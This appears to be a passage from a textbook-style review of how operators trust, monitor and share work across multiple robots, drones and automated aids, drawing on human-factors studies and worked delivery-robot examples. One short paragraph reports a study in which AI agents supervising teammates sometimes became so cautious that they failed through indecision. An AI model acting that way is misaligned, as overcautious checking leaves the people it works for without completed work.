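With system-wide trust, the operator's trust is 7 points too low for each good robot and 28 points too high for the bad one, Robot 2. An operator who expects to complete 80% of trips when driving by hand should take over Robot 2. The operator would do so with component-specific trust, but would leave it in automatic control with system-wide trust. If the operator's self-confidence were 90, system-wide trust would lead them to prefer driving all five robots by hand, which one person cannot do.

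When distrust spreads from one robot to the others, the operator also spends more time checking them. Suppose the operator normally views each robot's camera for ten seconds every ten minutes, and checks twice as often on any robot they have stopped trusting. Doubling the checks on Robot 2 adds one minute of viewing per hour, while doubling them on all five robots adds five minutes.

### Experiments with gauges

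Keller and Rice (2009) tested the two predictions in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. Their 36 participants tracked a moving target in a simulated drone flight while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid. The aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability, as the theory of system-wide trust predicts.

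Later work usually cites Keller and Rice's journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe its task as a simulated flight with two gauges, in which the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable and participants could accept or ignore their advice. They also point out that the sample was small and came from a single university, and that with only two gauges, one unreliable aid made up half of the system.

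If operators average reliability across the aids, the effect should be weaker in systems with more gauges. If one aid is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect, the average is 85% with two aids, 92.5% with four and just over 96% with eight. An operator who averaged would rate a perfect aid 15 percentage points too low with two aids and less than 4 points too low with eight.

Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and dropped the tracking task. They reported that the unreliable aid still affected how participants treated the others. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight gauges, seven with perfect aids and one with an aid that was either perfect or 70% reliable. Distrust still spread from the unreliable aid to the perfect ones. If participants simply averaged reliability across all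 eight aids, their trust in each perfect aid would fall by about four points, so the results count against averaging only if the loss was clearly larger.

### False alarms spread more than misses

The unreliable aid in the eight-gauge experiment either gave false alarms, announcing failures that had not happened, or missed real failures. In Meyer's scheme, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people stop acting on its alarms, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because people start checking when the aid is silent.

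Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report on the same design, with one aid 70% reliable and seven 100% reliable. Both false alarms and misses affected how people treated the seven perfect aids. False alarms had the stronger effect on both compliance and reliance, although Meyer's scheme implies that misses should affect reliance more.

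A possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Someone who responds to a false alarm looks at the gauge and sees that nothing is wrong, whereas a miss goes unnoticed unless the person happens to be looking. If so, an operator at the delivery desk might become wary of the whole fleet after Robot 2 sends three needless requests for help, but lose no trust in any robot when Robot 4 drives down the wrong street without alerting anyone.

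### Four drones, one of them inaccurate

Reading gauges is much simpler than supervising vehicles. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) therefore used a simulation in which each participant worked with four drones. Software on each drone classified targets as friendly or enemy, and participants could check an image themselves before accepting the classification.

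When one drone was inaccurate and participants received information about performance, they made less accurate decisions, checked the software's classifications more often and spent longer checking. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those three were always right.

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, note that the information did keep participants from trusting all four drones equally. Trust in the good drones still fell, so this result belongs in the middle row of the table above. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, found something similar with four gauges and aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but the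 rates at which people agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

Making the units look different did not lead people to judge them separately either. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues (2018) in which half of the participants supervised four similar drones and the other half supervised drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Trust ratings and compliance were system-wide in both groups. Participants presumably noticed the differences but had no reason to think that a drone's colour affected its reliability.

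### When people do tell units apart

In the earliest experiments, which used Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, one of the three subsystems sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly. Operators' trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

In *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) used a simulated process-control task and found that distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the same system. This pattern is sensible because two functions of one pump controller are more likely to share a fault than a pump and a heater are. However, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), a replication of this study, produced data patterns inconsistent with the original ones, so this limit on the spread of distrust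 needs more evidence.

Several differences between the plant and gauge experiments could explain the disagreement. The plant's components did different jobs, whereas the gauges and their aids were nearly identical. Plant operators could also switch a component to manual control. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may fall back on system-wide trust when time pressure or a demanding second task leaves them little freedom in how they use automation. Lee and Moray's participants also had more practice. Lopez and colleagues count only three studies of this kind that ran over several days, and all three found evidence of component-specific trust. Most of the others gave people less than an hour with the system.

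These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differed in all of these ways at once. Running the eight-gauge task for a week would show whether practice alone is enough to change the result. If it is, many laboratory results describe new operators better than experienced ones.

In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), participants worked with two aids in a simulation of ground robots searching an office building. Their trust in each aid and reliance on it followed its actual reliability, but the other aid's reliability biased both. The size and direction of this bias depended on whether participants believed they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots, so an unreliable aid can sometimes make a reliable one look better.

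### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether giving each unit its own name and voice would keep people's trust in one unit separate from their trust in the others. Eighty-two students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by leaving a room to a voice assistant. Half of them had a single assistant for all the rooms, and the rest had a different assistant for each room.

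The automation in all four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living room's automation was 60% reliable, and after each failure the assistant told the participant which room had failed. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each block.

| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
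| Trust, average of other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Trials using automation, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Trials using automation, average of other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. Trust in the living room also fell with one voice, but trust in the other three rooms rose. The interaction between number of voices, room and reliability accounted for about 17% of the variance in trust not explained by other factors (partial eta squared = 0.172). The number of voices did not significantly affect how often people used the automation.

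With one voice, a failure in the living room changed trust in every room, so Lopez and colleagues conclude that the single voice promoted system-wide trust and the four voices promoted component-specific trust. This stretches the term "system-wide trust", which in the gauge experiments meant that good units lost trust because of a bad one. Here the good rooms gained trust, and the gap in trust between them and the bad room was 44 points with one voice and 18 with four. In Lee and See's terms, the single-voice group's trust had better resolution.

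Trust in the reliable rooms may have risen because they looked better beside the unreliable one, as in some of Ross's conditions. Or it may have risen because people gained experience with the automation. They had left each room to the automation on only about four of the first 12 trials, so a rating of 46 may have reflected how little they had seen. But the group with four voices had the same number of trials, and its trust in the reliable rooms did not rise. A comparison group whose rooms all stayed reliable would show how much trust rises with experience alone.

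The experiment gives designers little reason to add voices. The voices changed what people reported more than what people did, and the group without voices distinguished more clearly between the rooms.

### What an operator learns from occasional looks

Divided attention can also make an operator slow to tell units apart, even if the operator's trust is entirely component-specific. The following calculation, which is not a published result, illustrates this with Gao and Lee's reliance equations.

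In the earlier case, a sensor fault cuts Robot 2's capability to 0.3. With a fairly clear display (b1 = 2), an operator who watches continuously takes over at step 3. If the operator instead looks at one robot per step, in rotation, they see Robot 2 only at steps 1, 6, 11 and so on. Between looks, the operator's belief about Robot 2 does not change, but their trust still moves halfway towards that belief at each step.

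| Step | Looks at Robot 2? | Belief | Trust | Preference for automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 2 | No | 0.65 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| 3 | No | 0.65 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| 4 | No | 0.65 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| 5 | No | 0.65 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| 7 | No | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.28 (takes over) |

The operator takes over at step 7 instead of step 3, although the robot, the display and the operator's willingness to act are the same. Even then, the operator believes Robot 2's capability is 0.48, well above the true value of 0.3.

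A takeover at step 7 is the best case, because the operator first looks at the unit immediately after the fault. If the operator has just moved on when the fault occurs, the first look comes at step 5 and the takeover at step 11. Gao and Lee assume that the belief about a unit the operator cannot observe drifts back towards its starting value (b0 = 50). If it does so between looks, the takeover in the table moves from step 7 to step 8.

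An operator who checks so few trips may not know which robot is unreliable. A robot that fails on 40% of its trips has a 36% chance of completing any two trips without a fault. After checking two trips by each robot, the operator could easily have seen Robot 2 succeed twice and Robot 5 have its only failure of the month.

In these experiments, a participant who gives four aids similar ratings may be spreading distrust from one to the others, or may not yet have learned which one is unreliable. Feedback on each unit should help in the second case. Distrust still spread when participants had performance information, so a lack of information probably does not explain all of it. However, a person busy with other gauges may not take in the feedback.

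### How far distrust travels

Rice and colleagues tested whether distrust would spread between devices with different functions, whereas the gauge and drone studies used devices that did the same job. In an online survey, they asked 94 people in the United States to imagine a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake because the automation had failed. Everyone then rated their trust in the mask system, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video screen on a scale from −3 to +3.

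People who read about the failure gave lower ratings to the other devices as well as the oxygen masks. The difference between the groups accounted for 37% of the variance not explained by other factors. The figure was 33% in a second survey, in which 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light and rated devices such as the cruise control and anti-lock brakes. These effects are large, but they include the drop in trust in the failed device itself, so they do not measure only the spread of distrust to the other devices. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, by Winter, Rice and Reid, used the same oxygen-mask scenario, and Rice and colleagues report that trust in all the devices fell there too.

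Rice and colleagues also tested which characteristics predicted a loss of trust in the devices that had not failed. Only negative feelings about automation failures did, explaining 21% of the variance in the first survey and 18% in the second. They conclude that system-wide trust affects people regardless of gender, age or income, but analyses of 49 people in one survey and 61 in the other are too small to support this. They also calculated each person's loss of trust by comparing their rating with the average of the group that read about no failure, so someone who distrusts all machines would seem to have lost trust because of the masks.

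People also carry over their experience with AI software from one algorithm or task to another. In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), people used the same AI for three tasks, and it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. For every 10 points higher their estimate of its accuracy was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the grammar task thinking the AI was right 40% of the time would therefore start travel planning with an estimate about 12 to 16 points lower than someone who finished the image questions with an estimate of 80%. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju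 also reanalysed this experiment in *The Belief Update Gate*.

Moral judgements of one system can also spread to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), an experiment with 720 people, a chatbot's immoral action led people to judge chatbots in general as less moral. The experiment measured attitudes, so it does not show that people would rely less on other chatbots.

Both patterns also occur when the supervisor is an AI model. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often AI agents chose to pay for checks on their teammates' work. After a failure, some models concentrated their checks on the teammate that had failed, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. Agents that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

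### When one unit's failure is evidence about the others

Operators often have good reason to suspect units that have something in common with the one that failed. Much of this research nevertheless treats system-wide trust as a mistake, which it was in the gauge and drone experiments because the other units worked perfectly.

Suppose Robot 2 loses its position, and the operator thinks the cause is equally likely to be the robot's own antenna or last night's map update, which went to all five robots. If the update is the cause, the other four will fail on 40% of their trips, but if the antenna is the cause, they will fail on the usual 5%. The operator should therefore expect the other four to fail on 22.5% of their trips, more than four times the normal rate, and should start checking all of them.

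That suspicion should fade as the other robots complete trips without a fault. After one such trip, the probability that the update is to blame falls from 50% to 39%. After five, it is about 9%, and the expected failure rate has fallen to 8%. An operator who is just as wary of the whole fleet a week later is making an error, unless they have not been watching the other robots.

By this standard, some of the survey respondents may have been reasonable. Oxygen masks and landing gear share no software, but the same airline maintains both, so a passenger who hears about a failure in one might wonder about the other. Biswas and colleagues treat judging the AI afresh on each task as the rational benchmark, but someone who knows that the same AI does all three tasks has some reason to carry an opinion from one to another. In such cases, it is more useful to ask whether people carry over too much.

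An operator supervising a swarm may do better to judge the group than the individual robots. Lee compares swarms of simple robots to honeybees, whose colony adjusts its search for food without depending on any individual bee. In such a swarm, one broken robot is weak evidence of how well the group is searching, and an operator who judged separately how far to trust each of several hundred robots would waste attention.

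Operators may also need to stop using reliable units that they still trust. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works, so the operator should stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable. Similarly, if one of the two delivery robots carrying a wardrobe keeps losing its way, the operator should stop both, however much they trust the other.

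Walliser and colleagues recommend carefully designed cues and training to reduce system-wide trust. The right response depends on what the units share, so one useful cue would be a display mark showing which robots run the same software version or received the same update. If only Robots 2, 3 and 5 had the new map, the operator would know to check Robots 3 and 5 after Robot 2 failed and could keep checking Robots 1 and 4 on the usual schedule.

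## How workload and reliance affect each other

An operator who knows which robots share a faulty map still needs time to check them. Each extra robot leaves less time for checking, and the faults the operator then misses can create more work.

### How late discoveries add work

Suppose each delivery robot needs six minutes of routine help an hour and has a silent fault every two hours on average. The operator spends the remaining time looking at each robot in turn for ten seconds. A fault takes one minute to fix if the operator notices it immediately. Each minute of delay adds another minute to the fix, because the operator has to drive the robot back from where it strayed.

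| Robots | Routine help per hour | Looking | Repairs | Time between looks at each robot | Average delay in noticing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 min | 25 min | 5 min | 2 min | 1 min |
| 6 | 36 min | 15 min | 9 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 7 | 42 min | keeps shrinking | keep growing | keeps growing | keeps growing |

Adding the sixth robot nearly doubles the repair work, although the robots are no less reliable than before. With seven robots, the work no longer fits into the hour. Routine help takes 42 minutes, and repairs would take 3.5 minutes if the operator noticed every fault at once. That leaves 14.5 minutes for checking the robots, enough to look at each one about every five minutes. But faults then go unnoticed for about 2.4 minutes on average, which adds 8.5 minutes of repairs. The operator has to take this time from checking, so the next faults last longer and take even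 longer to repair. A planner who assumed that the operator would notice every fault immediately would expect help and repairs to take only 76% of the hour.

At each step, the operator checks the robots less, and so relies on them more, without trusting them more. Trust may increase later. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, an experiment on rare failures, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Trust fell among people who noticed the errors and rose among those who didn't. An operator who was at first too busy to check may therefore come to believe that checking is unnecessary.

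### When reliance frees time

The operator can also solve this problem by relying on some of the robots. Suppose three of the seven robots can detect their own faults and always alert the operator. The operator can then stop checking those three and look at each of the other four every 3.7 minutes, and all the work fits into the hour.

If the operator wrongly believed that those three robots could detect their faults, the schedule would be the same and would seem to work just as well at first. But the three robots would have an average of 1.5 silent faults an hour, which nobody would notice until a customer complained. The benefit of relying on a robot depends on what the robot can do, so an experimenter cannot tell good reliance from bad by counting the operator's checks.

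Even justified reliance helps only if the operator uses the freed time well. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of student pilots who flew a simulated drone while watching for faults on its gauges. Pilots with a perfect alarm looked at the gauges 5.7% of the time, compared with 13% for pilots with no alarm. They spent more time on the camera view, where they had to spot small camouflaged targets, but this produced no visible gain. They found 82% of the targets and the pilots with no alarm found 89%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

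### Missed failures when there is other work to do

The best-known evidence that workload and reliance act together comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In the study, 40 people used a simplified flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch themselves. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or alternated between the two every ten minutes.

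After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability alternated. Both groups had the same tasks, so workload alone cannot explain the difference. Constant reliability alone cannot explain it either, because when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. The problem appeared when people had other work and no change in reliability prompted them to keep checking the automation.

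Later work with several automated displays supports the effect of workload but not a simple effect of reliability. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three displays whose automation was 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They caught fewer automation failures under high workload, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Detection barely changed with reliability, and eye tracking showed that people divided their attention roughly equally among the displays.

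The experiments provide less evidence on whether late discoveries create more work. In Wickens and colleagues' simulation, for example, an unnoticed gauge failure lasted only 30 seconds before a loud alarm announced it, so it had no time to grow into a larger job, as a failure does when a robot keeps driving away from its route. The runaway growth in the seven-robot example follows from its assumptions about repairs, and nobody has measured it in these tasks.

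### Imperfect alarms under high workload

An unreliable alarm adds to the operator's workload. In two experiments published in 2006, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone from point to point, search for targets and monitor four gauges with the help of an alarm. When the alarm missed more failures, the pilots did worse at searching for targets, presumably because they were watching the gauges themselves. When it gave more false alarms, they responded less well to real failures. False alarms also seemed to make them check the gauges more while the alarm was silent, but the search task was not sensitive enough to confirm this.

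Wickens and colleagues used eye tracking to look for that extra checking. Their 39 pilots had either no alarm, a perfect alarm or one that was 60% reliable. Over ten gauge failures, one version of the unreliable alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. Workload was low when pilots were only steering and high when they were moving the camera to inspect a target.

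| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures noticed, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of looking time on gauges, low workload | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

At low workload, pilots noticed every failure, even with an unreliable alarm. At high workload, those with an unreliable alarm noticed far fewer failures than those with no alarm. A designer who tested these alarms only at low workload would have concluded that they were harmless, and even useful, because pilots responded faster with them.

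The two unreliable alarms caused different problems. Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures still looked at the gauges within about four seconds when it sounded. They also checked the gauges more often than pilots with no alarm, which left them less time for the camera. Pilots whose alarm mostly gave false warnings waited about 16 seconds before looking, then took about seven more to confirm that the failure was real. They also lost time while the alarm was silent, because they looked at the gauges about twice as often as pilots with a perfect alarm.

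Each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot had just ten failures to find. Dixon and colleagues later used many more alarm errors in their joystick task. Participants who had 32 false alarms in 80 trials controlled the joystick significantly worse than those with a perfect alarm, even on trials when the alarm stayed silent. This is stronger evidence that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

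An unreliable alarm can still be better than none. Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies and estimated that alarms become worse than none when their reliability falls below about 70%. In another laboratory experiment, with alarms that were between 69% and 94% reliable, every group that had an alarm monitored better than a group without one. But people with the least reliable alarm had to work harder for that benefit and did worse on another task. When an operator supervises several units, a poor alarm on one may therefore reduce performance on another.

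### When checking rarely is the right choice

Neville Moray argued that even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki therefore objected to calling operators complacent just because they missed a failure that they could have seen. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked and show that the operator checked less often.

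Such a rate depends on three quantities:

- *f*, the number of silent faults per minute
- *c*, the cost of each minute that a fault goes unnoticed
- *k*, the cost of one check, which is the value of what the operator could have done with that time

If the operator checks every *T* minutes, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of *T*/2 minutes. The total cost per minute is approximately:

cost = *f* × *c* × *T*/2 + *k*/*T*

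Longer intervals raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

best *T* = √(2*k* / (*f* × *c*))

Suppose Robot 4 has one silent fault every 1,000 minutes, each minute off course costs £2, and a ten-second check costs 10p of the operator's time. The cheapest regular schedule is one check every √(0.2 / 0.002) = 10 minutes, at a total cost of 2p a minute. An operator following this schedule would still miss about 60% of faults if an experimenter allowed four minutes to report each one.

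An operator who opens Robot 4's camera only twice in an eight-hour shift can fairly be called complacent, because that schedule costs about 24p a minute, 12 times as much as the best schedule of checking every ten minutes. Checking every minute is also a mistake, because it costs about 10p a minute. Smaller departures are harder to judge, because checking every five minutes or every 20 costs only 25% more than checking every ten. Calling an operator who checks every 15 minutes complacent would require very good estimates of the fault rate and the costs.

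Workload also changes the best rate of checking. During a rush, when several other robots need help, ten seconds of the operator's time might be worth 40p instead of 10p. The best interval between checks on Robot 4 then doubles to 20 minutes. A busy operator who checks less often may simply be responding to the higher cost of checking.

The same reasoning applies to the three displays in the 2019 experiment. If each display had the same number of events and every error were equally costly, the ideal number of looks at each would be proportional to the square root of its error rate. The displays with error rates of 30%, 15% and 5% should then get about 47%, 33% and 19% of the looks. Participants gave each about a third, so they checked the most reliable display too often and the least reliable one too seldom. They may not have had enough experience to know which displays were more reliable.

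*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a model of optimal checking to earlier data from a flight simulation with several tasks. People with constant, highly reliable automation had a less efficient monitoring strategy, which is consistent with complacency. But their strategy became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. In that model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, while in the Robot 4 calculation, more silent faults call for more frequent checks. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends partly on the researcher's assumptions about costs and about what the operator could know.

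The missed failures can still cause harm. If even the best available schedule misses too many faults, the operator needs fewer robots, quicker checks or robots that report more of their own faults. Telling the operator to be more careful would not help, because extra time spent checking one robot leaves less time for the others.

### Too little work

An operator with fewer demands should have more time to check the automated systems, but theories of underload predict that the operator may not use that time well. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the work becomes light. If so, an operator whose robots have run without problems for an hour would be less able to deal with three sudden failures than one who had been moderately busy.

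Fei Gao (not the Gao of Gao and Lee) modelled this process over time in a doctoral thesis at MIT. In the simulation, attention declines during long periods with little to do, and people then respond worse to an emergency, especially a difficult one. This is a reason to be careful about taking robots away from a busy operator, the usual remedy for overload. Doing so frees time for checking, but beyond some point the operator's attention drifts and the checks stop.

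Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested the obvious prediction that bored operators will leave more and more to the automation. In their study, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The drones flew themselves, and only about two tasks came up per minute. In the harder type of task, software marked the tanks it classified as hostile in an image and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had to confirm or change the recommendation within 20 seconds. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

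Accuracy on this task fell over the two hours, particularly with the less reliable software. Dependence, which the researchers measured as the share of recommendations that people confirmed, also fell, so tiredness did not lead participants to confirm recommendations by default.

People agreed with the recommendations less often, but not because they were checking more carefully. Each recommendation had only two possible answers, so getting better at rejecting wrong advice would have made people more accurate. Their accuracy fell along with their agreement, so they must have rejected good advice or let tasks time out more often. An operator can become less attentive without relying more on the automation, at least when every recommendation needs a response. If the software had acted by itself unless someone objected, the same lapses would have looked like growing reliance.

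### When the number of units changes

Workload can also depend on how many units the operator was supervising a moment earlier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed people seven-second clips of simulated drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished during each clip, and viewers then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers compared clips that had the same number of drones but came after a clip with a smaller, larger or equal-sized flock.

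In one study, 16 people watched flocks of 4 to 20 drones whose size changed by two drones at a time. Compared with no change, workload ratings tended to be the same or lower after an increase, and the same or higher after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues call these effects easing in and workload residue. Accuracy changed little. Another 18 people watched flocks of 8 to 24 drones, with jumps of four or more. The ratings showed the same pattern for jumps of four but not for larger ones. With jumps of eight or more, people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

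Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change in the number of units shocks the operator into a mental reset. They recommend adding units in small steps and, when the number has to fall, considering a large drop to clear the lingering effects of the earlier workload.

A simpler explanation for the ratings is that people repeat their previous rating when a change in the number of drones is hard to notice. A person who has just rated a clip with 12 drones as a 5 may also give a clip with ten drones a 5, but might give it a 3 after rating a clip with eight drones as a 3. This habit would produce both easing in and residue even if no mental effort carried over, and it would disappear when the change was too large to overlook. A workload measure that did not depend on ratings, such as performance on a second task, could distinguish the two explanations.

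The advice to add units gradually is still sensible, because large increases reduced accuracy. But an operator who takes on a new delivery robot also has to learn where it is, what it is carrying and how far to trust it. The seven-second clips were too short to show how long that takes, and participants had no automation to rely on.

### Better in routine running, worse in a failure

The usual response to high workload is to automate more of the work. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested how effective this is in a 2014 meta-analysis of 16 experiments. They ranked automation by degree, meaning how much of the work it does. Software that highlights a problem ranks low, software that recommends an action ranks higher, and software that acts by itself ranks higher still.

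As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people had less situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. People who do less of the work check the automation less, lose track of the situation and, over time, lose the skill to take over.

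Whether relying on automation saves an operator time overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose a new route planner saves the delivery operator 20 seconds per trip, but each failure takes 30 minutes longer to resolve because the operator no longer knows what the robot was doing. The planner saves time overall if it fails less than once in 90 trips. Even then, each failure adds 30 minutes of work at once while the other robots wait, whereas the time saved is spread over many trips.

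*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) used a simulation of air traffic control in which lower-degree automation highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. It concludes that providing both degrees of automation together can help if the higher-degree automation fails while the highlighting still works. If the highlighting fails too, people do worse, apparently because they rely on it to direct their attention. At the delivery desk, an orange outline around robots in trouble would be a good safeguard against a faulty route planner, unless losing the position signal would disable both.

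Designers can reduce the harm from automation failures without giving up all the benefits of automation. They can make the automation's current state easier to see, or let operators experience failures during training so they can recognize them. They can also choose a lower degree of automation where failures would be serious, but that gives the operator more work, which someone supervising seven robots may be unable to do.

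### Whether busier operators rely more

Operators check automation less when they are busy. The flight-simulator experiments and the work with three displays both support this, and the fact that people can't look at two things at once is enough to explain it. The evidence is less consistent on whether busy operators also switch automation on more often or accept more of its advice.

A 2022 analysis of a driving-simulator experiment shows that workload is hard to isolate. Sixteen people followed a lead car while dealing with gusts of wind, traffic and pedestrians, and could switch the automation on or off at any time. The automation controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering, and each version had a reliable and an unreliable form. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the trial that the driver spent with the automation on. They also grouped the drivers by their scores.

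| Reliance at the end of the trial | Speed only, reliable | Speed and steering, reliable | Speed only, unreliable | Speed and steering, unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 drivers | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Low scores (2 drivers) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Medium scores (11 drivers) | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| High scores (3 drivers) | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

Reliability made a difference of about 0.35. Drivers needed some time to discover how reliable the automation was, and for about the first 50 seconds they used the unreliable automation slightly more than the reliable automation.

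The type of automation made a difference of only about 0.1. Drivers who had to steer had more to do and kept the automation on for longer, so the analysis suggests that higher workload can increase its use. Another explanation in the analysis is that drivers expected automation with fewer functions to make fewer serious mistakes. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because automating the steering both reduced the driver's work and gave the automation more ways to fail.

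The differences between the score groups are weaker evidence. The low-scoring drivers used the unreliable speed-and-steering automation for more than half of the trial, which looks like over-reliance, while the high-scoring drivers used it for less than a fifth. But with two drivers in one group and three in the other, one person's habits could account for most of that gap. The scores also depended on how well people drove, so poor drivers may have had both low scores and a good reason to use the automation.

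An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues points in the opposite direction. It used the same drone simulator as Wohleber and colleagues but made the work very demanding, and overloaded people neglected more tasks and were more inclined to disuse the automation. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that workload, trust and risk interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use automation.

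Some of the conflict probably comes from how much effort it takes to rely on the automation in each task. Leaving Robot 3 in automatic control takes no effort, so a busy operator will tend to do it. Accepting a recommendation about a tank takes the same look and click as rejecting it, so a busy operator gains little by accepting unless they skip the look. High workload should therefore increase reliance most when the automation is already running and the operator has to act to stop it. An experimenter could test this by giving the same operators the same robots at two levels of workload and varying whether each robot continues by itself or waits for approval.

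## Several operators sharing one set of units

A company can relieve an overloaded operator by adding a second one. Suppose the delivery desk now has ten robots and two operators, Ana and Ben. The company can assign five robots to each, or it can let both help any robot that needs it. Researchers call the second arrangement a shared pool or a call centre.

### What a common queue gains

The robots in the fan-out example run for 90 seconds on average and then need 15 seconds of help. If both times vary randomly, as before, and the operators notice every call at once, queueing theory gives these averages:

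| | Five robots each | Ten robots shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before help starts | 12.3 s | 6.3 s |
| Robots running | 7.7 | 8.1 |

Pooling halves the wait because neither operator sits idle while a robot needs help. When each operator has a separate set of five robots, about 24% of the time one operator is idle while a robot in the other's set waits. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey cite a proof that one common queue gives a shorter average wait than separate queues when requests arrive and operators work at the same rates. They warn that pooling does not always help, because real operators differ in skill and effort.

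If sharing makes each repair about two and a half seconds longer, it no longer reduces the number of robots standing still. Ben could easily spend that long working out where one of Ana's robots is and what it was doing.

Ana and Ben could compromise by helping their own robots first and each other's only when they would otherwise be idle. If all repairs take equally long on average, the wait is still 6.3 seconds, and the person who knows each robot does more of its repairs.

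Silent failures don't join a queue, so pooling affects them differently. Suppose each operator can check one robot every 24 seconds. If each has five robots, each operator checks every one of them once every two minutes, and a fault goes unnoticed for one minute on average. If Ana and Ben instead each go round all ten robots without coordinating, the average delay rises to 80 seconds, because Ben sometimes checks a robot that Ana has just checked.

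In return, every robot in a shared pool has two observers. If only Ana supervises Robot 4 and she does not recognise the street it has strayed into, nobody will catch the mistake. If she and Ben share the robot, Ben reaches it after two minutes on average. Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, call this the redundant observer advantage.

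### Assigned and shared robots in search and rescue

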